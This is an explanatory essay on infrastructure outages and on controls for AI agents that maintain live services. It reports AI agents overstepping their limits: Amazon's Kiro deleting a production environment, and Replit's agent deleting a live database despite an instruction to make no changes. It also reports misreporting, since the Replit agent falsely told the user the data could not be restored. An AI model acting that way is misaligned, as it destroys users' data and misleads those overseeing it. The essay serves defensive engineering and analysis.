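Google Cloud had a similar outage on 12 June 2025, after it released code gradually but let the data that code read spread all at once. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints in full, the

outage involved Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. The rollout went smoothly because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy triggered it, and no such policy existed yet. Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it read the blank fields. Each time it restarted, it read them and crashed again.

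A longer bake time would not have helped, because 14 days without running the code provided no more evidence than one hour. Only requests that run the new lines test them, so the total number of requests that reach a canary is a poor measure of how thoroughly it has tested a change.

Google had built a "red button", a switch that turns off the new quota check without a new release. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the switch everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered quickly, but in the largest ones so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Service Control lacked the usual remedy, which is for each copy to wait a random and increasing time before it tries again.

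Google says it would have caught the fault in staging, its test environment, if it had put the new check behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on gradually for chosen projects. This is plausible only if somebody also tested the check with a policy that triggered the fault, because a flag does not supply the unusual data that makes a feature fail. Google's promise to copy global data in increments, leaving time to detect problems, addresses the cause more directly. It applies even when there is a business reason to copy the data almost instantly. Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through if a check breaks. That is reasonable for a quota check, but a broken security check that lets every request through may be worse than an outage.

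At Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, a gradual change in one system caused sudden failures in another. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November it was slowly changing permissions on a group of database servers. A query on those servers generated a "feature file" for the company's bot detector, which estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. The query did not specify a database, so on servers with the new permissions it returned extra copies of many entries, and the file more than doubled in length. The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic had room for 200 entries, well above the usual 60 or so, and crashed when it received more.

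Cloudflare rolled out the permission change in stages, but it generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network at once, because attackers change their methods quickly. Suppose a tenth of the database servers have the new permissions and each file comes from a server chosen at random. Each file then has a one in ten chance of being bad, and the chance of at least one bad file within an hour, or 12 files, is 72 percent. The early stages of the rollout affected how often the network failed, but each bad file still reached the whole network.

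This also made the outage harder to diagnose. The network recovered whenever a good file arrived and failed again with the next bad one, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem within minutes, but the engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24 UTC, about three hours after the first errors. They then put an older file into the queue by hand.

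Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash on the oversized file. Instead, it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have blocked many real people. Unlike the crashes in the new version, this fault did not show up in error rates. Cloudflare has since begun to apply the same checks to its own generated files as to files from users, which should stop an oversized file regardless of which change produced it.

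### Two copies of one automation

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began without a release. Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS) to get its current addresses. These change often as AWS adds machines and removes broken ones, so AWS automated the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the addresses to use. Three identical Enactors, in separate data-centre zones, apply the plans independently so that updates can continue if one fails.

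An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. Normally it finishes soon afterwards. On 19 October one Enactor ran into unusual delays, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address its check was out of date. The sequence is easier to follow with invented plan numbers:

| Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then gets stuck | | 9 |
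| Still stuck | Applies plan 50 | 50 |
| Applies plan 10 | Starts to delete very old plans | 10 |
| | Deletes plan 10 | None |

Deleting the plan removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region and left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all the Enactors from applying another plan. The fault was a race condition, meaning that it depended on the order in which two processes acted. Each Enactor followed its rules. The first had confirmed that its plan was newer, and the second deleted a plan that was many generations old. A test of one Enactor would have passed, and so would most tests of two, because the fault required a long delay at a particular moment.

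AWS's engineers had to repair the records by hand, and they restored all the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the effects lasted much longer. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them while DynamoDB was down. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, the attempts took so long that they expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

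Another automated system then made the outage worse. AWS's load balancers began sending health checks to new machines whose network connections weren't ready. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the system repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back until engineers turned off the automatic response. AWS later decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition.

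### A fault from July that appeared in November

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 had the longest delay between release and failure. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix on the network gateway servers that connect users to email and many other services. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), citing Microsoft's preliminary account, reports that the fix passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, a defect in the fix made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had load-tested mainly weaker machines with fewer cores because it expected them to fail first.

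In its final report, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect on 12 November. Some gateway capacity was out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance. In its preliminary report, according to Constantin, it had instead attributed the loss to an unrelated issue the day before and put it at nearly 14 percent. Microsoft considers this combination of conditions normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

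Even ordinary conditions may rarely occur together. Suppose gateway capacity is low on one day in ten and Teams traffic moves on one day in 20, independently of each other. Both would happen on about one day in 200, so a five-day rollout would have about a 2.5 percent chance of including such a day. A canary could have a perfectly matched control and enough requests for any statistical test, and still miss the fault because nothing triggered it during the rollout.

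Once servers began to fail, Microsoft's automatic failover sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then failed too. Failover works when a single machine breaks, because the others can easily share its work, but it does harm when the cause is overload. If 80 percent of a service's servers stop responding, each of the rest faces five times its usual traffic. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers were down. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the barriers meant to keep a failure within one region did not work, and that email could not switch to another gateway because of its scale.

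Engineers also tried undoing recent updates, but this did not help because the defect was months old, as The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) explains. They had to find the cause and write a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. They finished about 15 hours after the failures began. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* puts the whole disruption at just under 24 hours.

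### What to expect when agents maintain services

Strict gates on an agent's code give little protection if the agent can also change production by another route. If an agent edits settings, loads data, runs database commands or removes stuck records as well as opening pull requests, each of these routes needs its own gate. Amazon's incidents involving direct access to production, in which AI tools played a part, are a more direct test of this.

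The Azure cleanup of 9 October is a useful precedent because engineers bypassed a safeguard without malice. The protection system blocked the bad metadata, but engineers then cleaned up after the block by a route that had no protection, and the metadata got through. An agent told to clear a stuck record could easily do the same, since bypassing the block may be the quickest way to finish. An instruction to respect the gate helps only if the agent recognises that its action bypasses one, and Microsoft's engineers let the metadata through even though they presumably knew the system well. It is safer to withhold permission to bypass the gate, so that the cleanup command itself starts a staged rollout.

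Agents are also likely to increase the number of dormant faults by making more changes. Suppose that one change in 10,000 contains a dormant fault, which is triggered after 100 days on average. A service with 50 changes a day would have an outage of this kind about every 200 days. With 1,000 changes a day, it would have one about every ten days and would contain about ten dormant faults at any time. A longer bake time would barely reduce these numbers, because few of the faults would be triggered in an extra day or even a week.

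These outages would also be harder to undo. Returning the service to its state 100 days earlier would remove 5,000 changes in the slower case and 100,000 in the faster one, including security fixes. The team would instead have to find the faulty change and reverse only that one, as Microsoft did in November. Repeated halving could find it in only 13 tests among 5,000 changes or 17 among 100,000, but each test must recreate the conditions that triggered the fault, and the team may not yet know them. Later changes may also depend on the faulty one, which would make it harder to reverse on its own.

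However, teams could lower the rate of dormant faults per change. Google's quota check lacked ordinary error handling, an omission that a careful reviewer or an automated tool can spot before anything triggers the fault. Microsoft has expanded its use of fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find combinations engineers would not have thought of. Agents could make such tests easier to write. A team could also require every new piece of code to run during the canary, using artificial requests or data if real ones don't reach it. In Google's case, sending one artificial policy with blank fields to one region would have exposed the fault.

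Teams should also be careful about letting an agent decide which release becomes the last known good. On 29 October, Azure's last known good was only as reliable as the health checks behind it. If an agent wrongly judges a release to be healthy and the system then saves it as the version to return to, that one mistake lets the fault through and makes the rollback useless. Keeping several older versions would partly help, as would waiting days before replacing the last known good, but neither would have been enough for the Microsoft 365 fault, which was in every version from the preceding three months.

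The DynamoDB outage suggests that several agents working on one service could also interfere with each other. AWS had three Enactors, which makes three pairs that could conflict. Twenty agents make 190 pairs. The Enactors all had the same job, but agents may have different ones. An agent that turns off idle servers to save money and an agent that keeps spare capacity for emergencies can each do their job well and still undo each other's work.

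Agents may be more prone to stale checks than the Enactors were. An Enactor normally acts soon after its check, but an agent may read the state of a service, spend several minutes reasoning and running tests, and then apply a repair after another agent has changed the service. Version control systems prevent this for source code by refusing updates based on an outdated copy, but live settings often have no such protection. The standard solution is to make the check and the change a single indivisible step, so that an Enactor holding plan 10 would fail to write it once plan 50 was in place. As a second defence, a rule against deleting the plan in use would have left DynamoDB with old addresses instead of none.

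Such rules work only when automations conflict over the same record. They don't cover automations that interfere through the load they put on a service, as Microsoft's failover did when it moved traffic onto servers that were about to fail. A limit on how much any automation can change in a given time is cruder but covers more cases, because it gives people time to notice a problem. The limit matters even when only one automation is acting. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026) reports that in July 2026 faulty maintenance automation removed critical network routes in one of Microsoft's US regions and disrupted its services for several hours.

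In the DynamoDB outage, people had to repair the records because no Enactor could apply another plan, and AWS then turned off the automation in every region. To be able to do the same, a company that hands maintenance to agents needs a switch that the agents can't override and enough people who still know how to run the service by hand.

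## Amazon's incidents of 2025 and 2026: direct access to production

An AI agent that can run commands on a live service can take it down without proposing any change to its code. This apparently happened at AWS in December 2025, and press reports linked AI tools to outages of Amazon's online shop three months later. Amazon disputes much of the reporting but agrees that someone had more access to production than they should have had.

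### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, databases and settings on which a program runs.

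Developers often fix a broken development environment by deleting it and building a new one, which removes the fault without anyone having to find it. In production, this leaves customers without service until the rebuild is complete. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer operating them, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

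Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and the engineer's role allowed more than Amazon expected. Amazon says the same event could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It adds that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It has since required peer review for production access.

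These accounts are largely compatible. The agent could have chosen the deletion and the role could have permitted it. In its replies, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The two sides differ on how serious the event was, since Amazon calls it brief without giving a duration. It is also unclear from their accounts whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, while a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Either someone approved the deletion or someone had turned off the authorisation request, and the remedy depends on which of these happened.

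The newspaper reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement is about where it occurred.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but such mistakes become more frequent as the role's holder takes more actions. Suppose one production command in 100,000 is a destructive mistake, whether a person or an agent issues it. An engineer who issues 20 commands a week would make such a mistake about once in 96 years, while a group of agents that issues 2,000 a week would make one about every year. An excessive permission that did no harm for a decade can therefore become dangerous when agents use it, even if they are exactly as careful as people.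 Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no mistake rates with or without them.

### The shop's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. Amazon's public statement on the outages gives no figures, but internal documents obtained by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV give figures for two of them. On 2 March, the checkout displayed incorrect delivery times, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage of about six hours, when customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. A lost order is not always a lost sale, because some customers come back later.

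The documents attribute the 2 March incident partly to Q. They trace the 5 March outage to a production change deployed without Amazon's formal process for documenting and approving changes. Internal reviewers reportedly also found that one operator could make a far-reaching change with no automated validation.

Amazon responded with temporary rules for about 335 critical systems, including those for orders and payments. For 90 days, two people had to review each change, and engineers had to record it and get approval in an internal tool. An automated system also checked each change against the company's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the shop's technology, described the aim as "controlled friction". He promised more durable safeguards later. Some would be deterministic, using fixed rules that always produce the same result from the same input, and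 others would be run by AI agents.

In its public correction, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that its systems let the mistake have a wider effect than it should have, and that this underlying cause was unrelated to AI.

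That explanation accounts well for the scale of the damage, but not for how the mistake began. An engineer who relied on the old wiki page directly might have noticed its date or known that the system had changed. The AI tool's answer might not have included those warnings. Counting only AI-written code also misses this kind of influence, because the definition used for agent-authored changes classes this as a human change even though an AI tool supplied the idea behind it. A reviewer would have had to question the advice as well as the code.

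Whether AI contributed to a longer run of incidents remains disputed. A document prepared for a meeting on 10 March originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody removed the phrase before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this account to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to CNBC. The deletion might have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing finding, and the public evidence doesn't show which. According to CNBC, Treadwell acknowledged in his note that good practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

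A second dispute concerns who must approve AI-assisted work. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for it. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this and said the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims. The 90-day rules are consistent with the denial because they apply to every change in the listed systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the rules and Amazon's denial of any requirement specific to AI.

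It makes more sense to base rules on the system being changed than on the tool used to write the change. Engineers can't always say how much of an edit came from an AI, and some would have a reason not to disclose AI use if it meant a longer wait. The checkout, by contrast, is clearly important. However, the 5 March change had already bypassed one approval process, so a second will help only if the deployment system blocks changes that skip it.

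Amazon also changed its guidelines for engineers' roles, which by November 2026 emphasised results for customers over how much AI engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). This may reduce the pressure to use an agent where it doesn't fit, but it doesn't narrow any permissions.

### Why tests and canaries could not act

Deleting an environment does not change the code, so it does not trigger continuous integration. Even if the tests had run, they would probably have passed, because the deletion left Cost Explorer's code unchanged.

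A canary can't help either, because a deletion leaves no second version to compare. If one environment serves a whole region, deleting it affects every customer there. The separation between AWS regions limited the damage to one of the 39. AWS's staged pipeline doesn't protect against changes made outside it.

In the March outages, one permission covered too much. If one operator can change the whole shop in a single step, the canary share in the damage formula is 1. The loss of 6.3 million orders in six hours averages about 17,500 a minute. If the same change had reached 5 percent of customers first and Amazon had rolled it back after ten minutes, it would have lost about 8,750 orders. This estimate assumes that losses were even over the six hours and that Amazon could have applied the change to only part of the shop.

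Permissions therefore come before any other gate, because checks on an agent's pull requests don't stop it from using a database password. LeadDev similarly argues that the main danger of agentic tools is the access a team gives them, and that speed multiplies this danger because an agent doesn't stop to check whether a permitted action seems right. Examining an agent's access is more useful than asking whether the agent is trustworthy in general, because a team can list its permissions before it starts work.

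### The Replit deletion

A smaller incident in July 2025 shows that instructing an agent not to act does not remove its permission to act. Replit sells a service in which an agent builds and runs an application from a customer's description. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was trying the service and had told the agent to make no further changes without his approval. The agent deleted his live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

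The instruction failed because the agent still had a working connection to the live database. The agent was also wrong about recovery, and a customer who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. A team should find out what it can restore by practising on a copy, rather than rely on the agent that did the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on staging environments, where customers can try a change before release. Replit also planned a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not alter code, and Masad pointed customers to its one-click restoration from backups. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it removes the route to the live data, while the planning mode protects customers only when they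 leave it on.

### Controls on direct access

A narrow role permits only what a task needs. An agent that investigates slow pages in an online shop needs to read logs and perhaps restart a program, but not to delete servers or issue refunds. Treating an agent as an extension of its operator, as AWS reportedly did, gives it every permission the operator has collected, most of which have nothing to do with the task. Giving the agent its own narrow role avoids this, as long as the agent can't edit that role or switch to a broader one.

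Narrow roles are tedious to maintain. If a role is too narrow, the agent fails halfway through a repair, and a tired engineer may grant it full access to fix the problem. A team can reduce this temptation by starting with read access and adding specific, temporary permissions.

AWS now sells a tool for setting such limits, AWS Greenlight, which became available in preview on 1 December 2026. It lets a company define rules for its agents and uses automated reasoning, which proves statements by logic, to verify that the agents can't break them. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, explains that AWS presents this as a replacement for testing agents in one scenario after another. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every request that the rule describes.

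A proof still depends on the rule and the facts it uses. If a rule forbids agents from deleting anything labelled "production" and somebody forgot to label a live database, deleting that database obeys the rule. An agent that can't delete a database might still be able to start an old maintenance script that can. AWS's method would have been valuable in the Cost Explorer case if someone had written a rule against deleting live environments. But Amazon attributes that incident to permissions broader than it expected, and people can make the same mistake when they write a rule.

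Separate production credentials block the kind of direct access that Replit left open. A credential is a password, key or token that proves its holder's role to a system. The agent can have credentials for a test copy of the service, while only the deployment pipeline has those for production. The agent must then submit any change to the live service through the pipeline, where it is subject to the tests, the canary and the staged rollout. However, if the agent can read the pipeline's credentials in a settings file, it can still bypass these checks.

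Emergencies require an exception, because a broken pipeline can't deploy its own fix. A company can keep an emergency credential that expires after an hour, require a second person to release it, and log every command run with it. An hour is still long enough to delete a database, but these limits keep direct access rare enough for people to examine each use.

Two-person approval protects against harmful actions that a role's permissions allow. If each of two people independently misses one dangerous request in five, both will miss only one in 25. Their judgments are less independent if both read the agent's summary of the command's effects, because a mistake in the summary can mislead both. The approval screen should instead show data from the service itself, such as how many customers used the environment in the past hour and when the last successful backup finished.

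The approval also has to cover the specific action. Amazon describes its new safeguard as "mandatory peer review for production access", which could mean that a colleague approves each command or that a colleague approves a session in which the engineer and the agent can then do anything. Approving only the session would have stopped the Cost Explorer deletion only if the colleague had foreseen it.

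Requiring approval for every action doesn't work either. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read, each approver has to read for 100 minutes a day and will soon stop. Wheatley reports that many companies find that waiting for approvals defeats the purpose of automation. It makes more sense to let agents read logs and restart single machines without approval, and to require a second person's approval only for actions that destroy something or affect many customers.

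Deletion in stages gives a destructive action the bake time it otherwise lacks. An operator first cuts off traffic to an environment but leaves the environment running. If customers or other programs still depend on it, errors appear at once, and reconnecting it takes seconds. After some days the operator shuts down the servers but keeps the data. The system erases the data only after a further period, perhaps 30 days, and the agent has no permission to shorten that period.

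The order of the steps also matters. Kiro reportedly planned to delete the environment and then recreate it. If it had first built the new environment, sent 5 percent of the traffic there and compared the results with those from the old one, the repair would have been an ordinary canary release, and a failed rebuild would have done customers little harm. The team would have paid for two environments for a few hours. Some resources can't exist twice, for example because a name must be unique. For those, the team needs a planned interruption or a tested way to restore the old version.

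Waiting periods have drawbacks. Storing the data longer costs money, and privacy law can require a company to erase a customer's data by a deadline. A 30-day delay also doesn't help with a database that the company uses only for its yearly accounts.

### Actions that a rollback can't reverse

Because a rollback restores only the software, a team has to limit the damage from some actions before it runs them.

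A backup restores deleted data as it stood when the backup ran. If a shop backs up its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the backup is missing 14 hours of orders. Many databases can also keep a continuous log of changes, which lets the team replay everything up to the moment before the deletion. Restoration takes time even when nothing is missing. Copying ten terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes about 14 hours. The credential that can delete the database must not be able to delete its backups or its log, or a single mistaken cleanup could remove all three.

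A database migration changes how a database organises its data, and it is destructive if it discards something. Suppose the shop stores each discount as a percentage and wants to store it as an amount in cents. A single migration could convert the values and delete the old column. If the new program is faulty, rolling it back makes matters worse, because the old program reads from a column that no longer exists. A canary gives little protection because it shares the database with the control.

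The safer method splits the migration into steps that both versions of the program can tolerate:

1. Add the new column and leave the old one in place.
2. Release a version that writes to both columns but still reads the old one.
3. Fill in the new column for earlier orders and check the totals against the old column.
4. Release a version that reads the new column, starting with a canary.
5. Delete the old column after a waiting period, once nothing reads it.

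The team can go back at any point before the last step. An agent could do the first four steps through the usual gates, and a person could approve the fifth. The method takes longer and requires several releases, though agents should make the extra coding easy. But the waiting period has to be long enough to include programs that run infrequently, such as the one that prepares the monthly accounts.

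Payments can't always be fully reversed. A shop that charges a customer twice can send the money back, but the customer may already have incurred an overdraft fee. A shop that refunds the wrong people has to ask them to return the money. One common fault occurs when a program receives no reply to a payment request, tries again and pays twice. Attaching a unique identifier to each payment prevents this, because the payment system can recognise the repeated request. A spending limit reduces the damage from other faults. If an agent wrongly decided to refund 4,000 customers $25 each, it would pay out $100,000, but a limit of $2,000 an hour would stop it after 80 refunds and give someone a reason to investigate. The payment system has to enforce that limit, because an agent that has misunderstood the refund policy could also misjudge when to make an exception.

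Nobody can recall an email from a customer's inbox, but a program can hold messages in a queue for ten minutes before sending them so that an operator can cancel them. For a message to 200,000 customers, the shop could send 2,000 first and wait for replies before releasing the rest. This works like a canary release, except that people have to read the replies, because a message with the wrong price is delivered as reliably as a correct one. If the message reveals private information, even 2,000 copies are too many, so someone should check the text and the recipient list before any copies leave the queue.

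## Agent-written pull requests: what passing the tests shows

An agent without direct access to production has to submit its changes as pull requests, and automated tests are usually the first gate. Much of the public evidence about what happens next comes from AIDev, a dataset of agent-authored pull requests on GitHub. Its subset of better-known projects, those with more than 100 GitHub stars, contains 33,596 requests by five coding agents. The dataset dates from November 2025, so it describes the agents of that year.

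### Which requests projects merge

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71 percent of the agent-written pull requests in its sample. OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the sample, and the merge rate for the other agents' requests was 51 percent.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% |
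| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% |

These rates can't be used to rank the agents by skill, because the agents worked on different projects and tasks. Timing also matters, since an agent that opens a pull request only after its user has looked over the work will have fewer rejections than one that opens a request as soon as it starts.

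Merge rates also varied by task. Projects merged 84 percent of the requests that changed documentation, but only 64 percent of bug fixes and 55 percent of performance improvements. Mistakes in documentation can't crash the software. Tests rarely measure speed, so maintainers, who run a project and decide what to merge, have to check a claimed speed-up some other way.

Unmerged requests were larger and failed more CI checks. Ehsani and colleagues measured these differences with Cliff's delta. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged request, the chance that the unmerged one has more failed checks is 24 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer. The difference is 17 points for lines changed and 10 for files. In their statistical model, each additional failed check lowers the odds of a merge by about 15 percent. A request with a 71 percent chance of being merged would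 drop to 68 percent after one failed check and to 53 percent after five.

A failed check doesn't necessarily explain the rejection, though. The researchers recorded the checks on the last commit, the final saved edit in each request. Somebody will often repair failing tests before the merge if a maintainer wants the change, but the failures stay if nobody is interested. Neglect may therefore explain part of the difference.

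### Why studies of the same dataset disagree

Three teams read samples of the rejected requests and looked for the main reason behind each rejection. Ehsani and colleagues covered every kind of request. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only bug fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) does too, but leaves out Codex because the team couldn't establish what Codex had contributed to each fix.

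| Study | Requests sorted | Most common known reason | Failed tests or CI | No clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | No reviewer engaged (41%) | 18% | No such category |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | Another request solved the problem (22%) | 18% | 4% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | Inactivity (17%) | 7% | 49% |

Ehsani and colleagues put abandonment by reviewers at 38 percent, because their total includes 38 requests that had disappeared from GitHub.

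Sampling explains some of the disagreement. Codex wrote about 40 percent of all unmerged pull requests in the dataset and Claude Code only 2 percent, but Ehsani and colleagues balanced their sample across the five agents. Their percentages therefore reflect an average across agents more than an average across all unmerged pull requests.

The reasons fixes go unmerged differ sharply between agents. Alam and colleagues attribute 50 of 91 unmerged Codex fixes to failed tests, but 27 of 50 unmerged Devin fixes to inactivity. Devin wrote 32 percent of the fixes that projects closed without merging, but only 15 percent of those in the sample. Weighting each agent by its actual share of closed fixes raises inactivity from 9 to 18 percent of cases. Failed tests and fixes replaced by another pull request then each account for about 19 percent, so no single reason is clearly the most common.

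The Codex share is uncertain because the reasons that Alam and colleagues list for Codex add up to 108, not 91. The count of 50 is probably right, since the failed-test counts for all five agents add up to the study's overall figure of 59, but the share could be 46 percent instead of 55.

The readers also had to choose one label where several could fit. Suppose an agent's fix fails two tests, nobody comments, and a bot closes the request after a week. Ehsani and colleagues' definition would make this request abandoned, because no person engaged with it. Another reader could open the test results and label it a test failure. Abujadallah and colleagues' two readers disagreed on 93 of 306 requests, and a third reader settled the disagreements. Half of the requests in that sample were left without a reason, though many might have received one under a stricter rule about inactivity.

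When a pull request fails its tests and is never merged, the deployment gate has worked as intended. Abandonment is evidence about reviewers' time but provides little evidence about the code. None of the three studies can count the defects that got past the gate, because they follow pull requests only until they are merged.

The standard for merging code also changes over time. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects adopted agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so agents were probably not the cause. Developers who worked with agents also improved slightly on all three measures of testing.

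### Passing patches that maintainers would refuse

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) directly compares tests with human judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets the code from before the human fix and a description of what is wrong. Its patch passes if the code then satisfies a set of tests.

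METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests, for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI.

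The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68 percent of them. Since all 47 had already passed review, the rejections show how much such decisions vary. METR therefore counts 68 percent as a full score, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34 percent of the time gets 50 percent.

On this adjusted scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged even after the allowance for inconsistent reviewers. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, and about eight minutes if it meant the maintainers' approval.

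Maintainers refused patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or worked but were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests were now refused only for quality. GPT-5 had more quality problems than the Anthropic models.

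The distinction between clumsy and faulty patches matters for safety. A clumsy patch that works does no immediate harm to users, but when a patch passes the tests without solving the problem, or breaks something else, the tests have missed a fault. Human reviewers caught such faults in METR's experiment.

METR helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although real projects often require them. But it gave each agent a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable patches. The patches were also small, with the human fixes changing about 17 lines on average, so the results provide little evidence about larger changes.

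### What the tests leave open

Passing the tests shows only that a program gives the expected output for the inputs someone chose to test. Suppose a shop lowers its discount threshold from $200 to $100, and the tests try orders of $50, $100 and $250. A patch that keeps the old rule and adds a special case for exactly $100 passes all three, but a customer who spends $150 gets no discount.

A patch can also give the right price for every order at checkout and still leave a bug elsewhere. An agent might put a corrected copy of the discount rule in the checkout page instead of fixing the shared version. The program that prints invoices would then still use the old threshold, and if no test covers invoices, the suite passes. A maintainer who knows that invoices use the shared rule would see the problem at once. Tests written by the agent could leave the same gap, since the agent chooses their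 inputs.

Newer models have little room left to improve on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 97 to 98 percent of the tasks that take a person up to an hour, which make up most of the benchmark. Baker (2026) notes in *Passing tests are not enough* that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier. The problems included the design of its tests and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training.

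More recent benchmarks are designed to measure what a maintainer would look for. According to AI Beat (2026), the coding company Cognition worked on FrontierCode with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours constructing tasks. The maintainers wrote a scoring guide for each task that covers correct behaviour and other criteria, such as whether the patch might break existing features.

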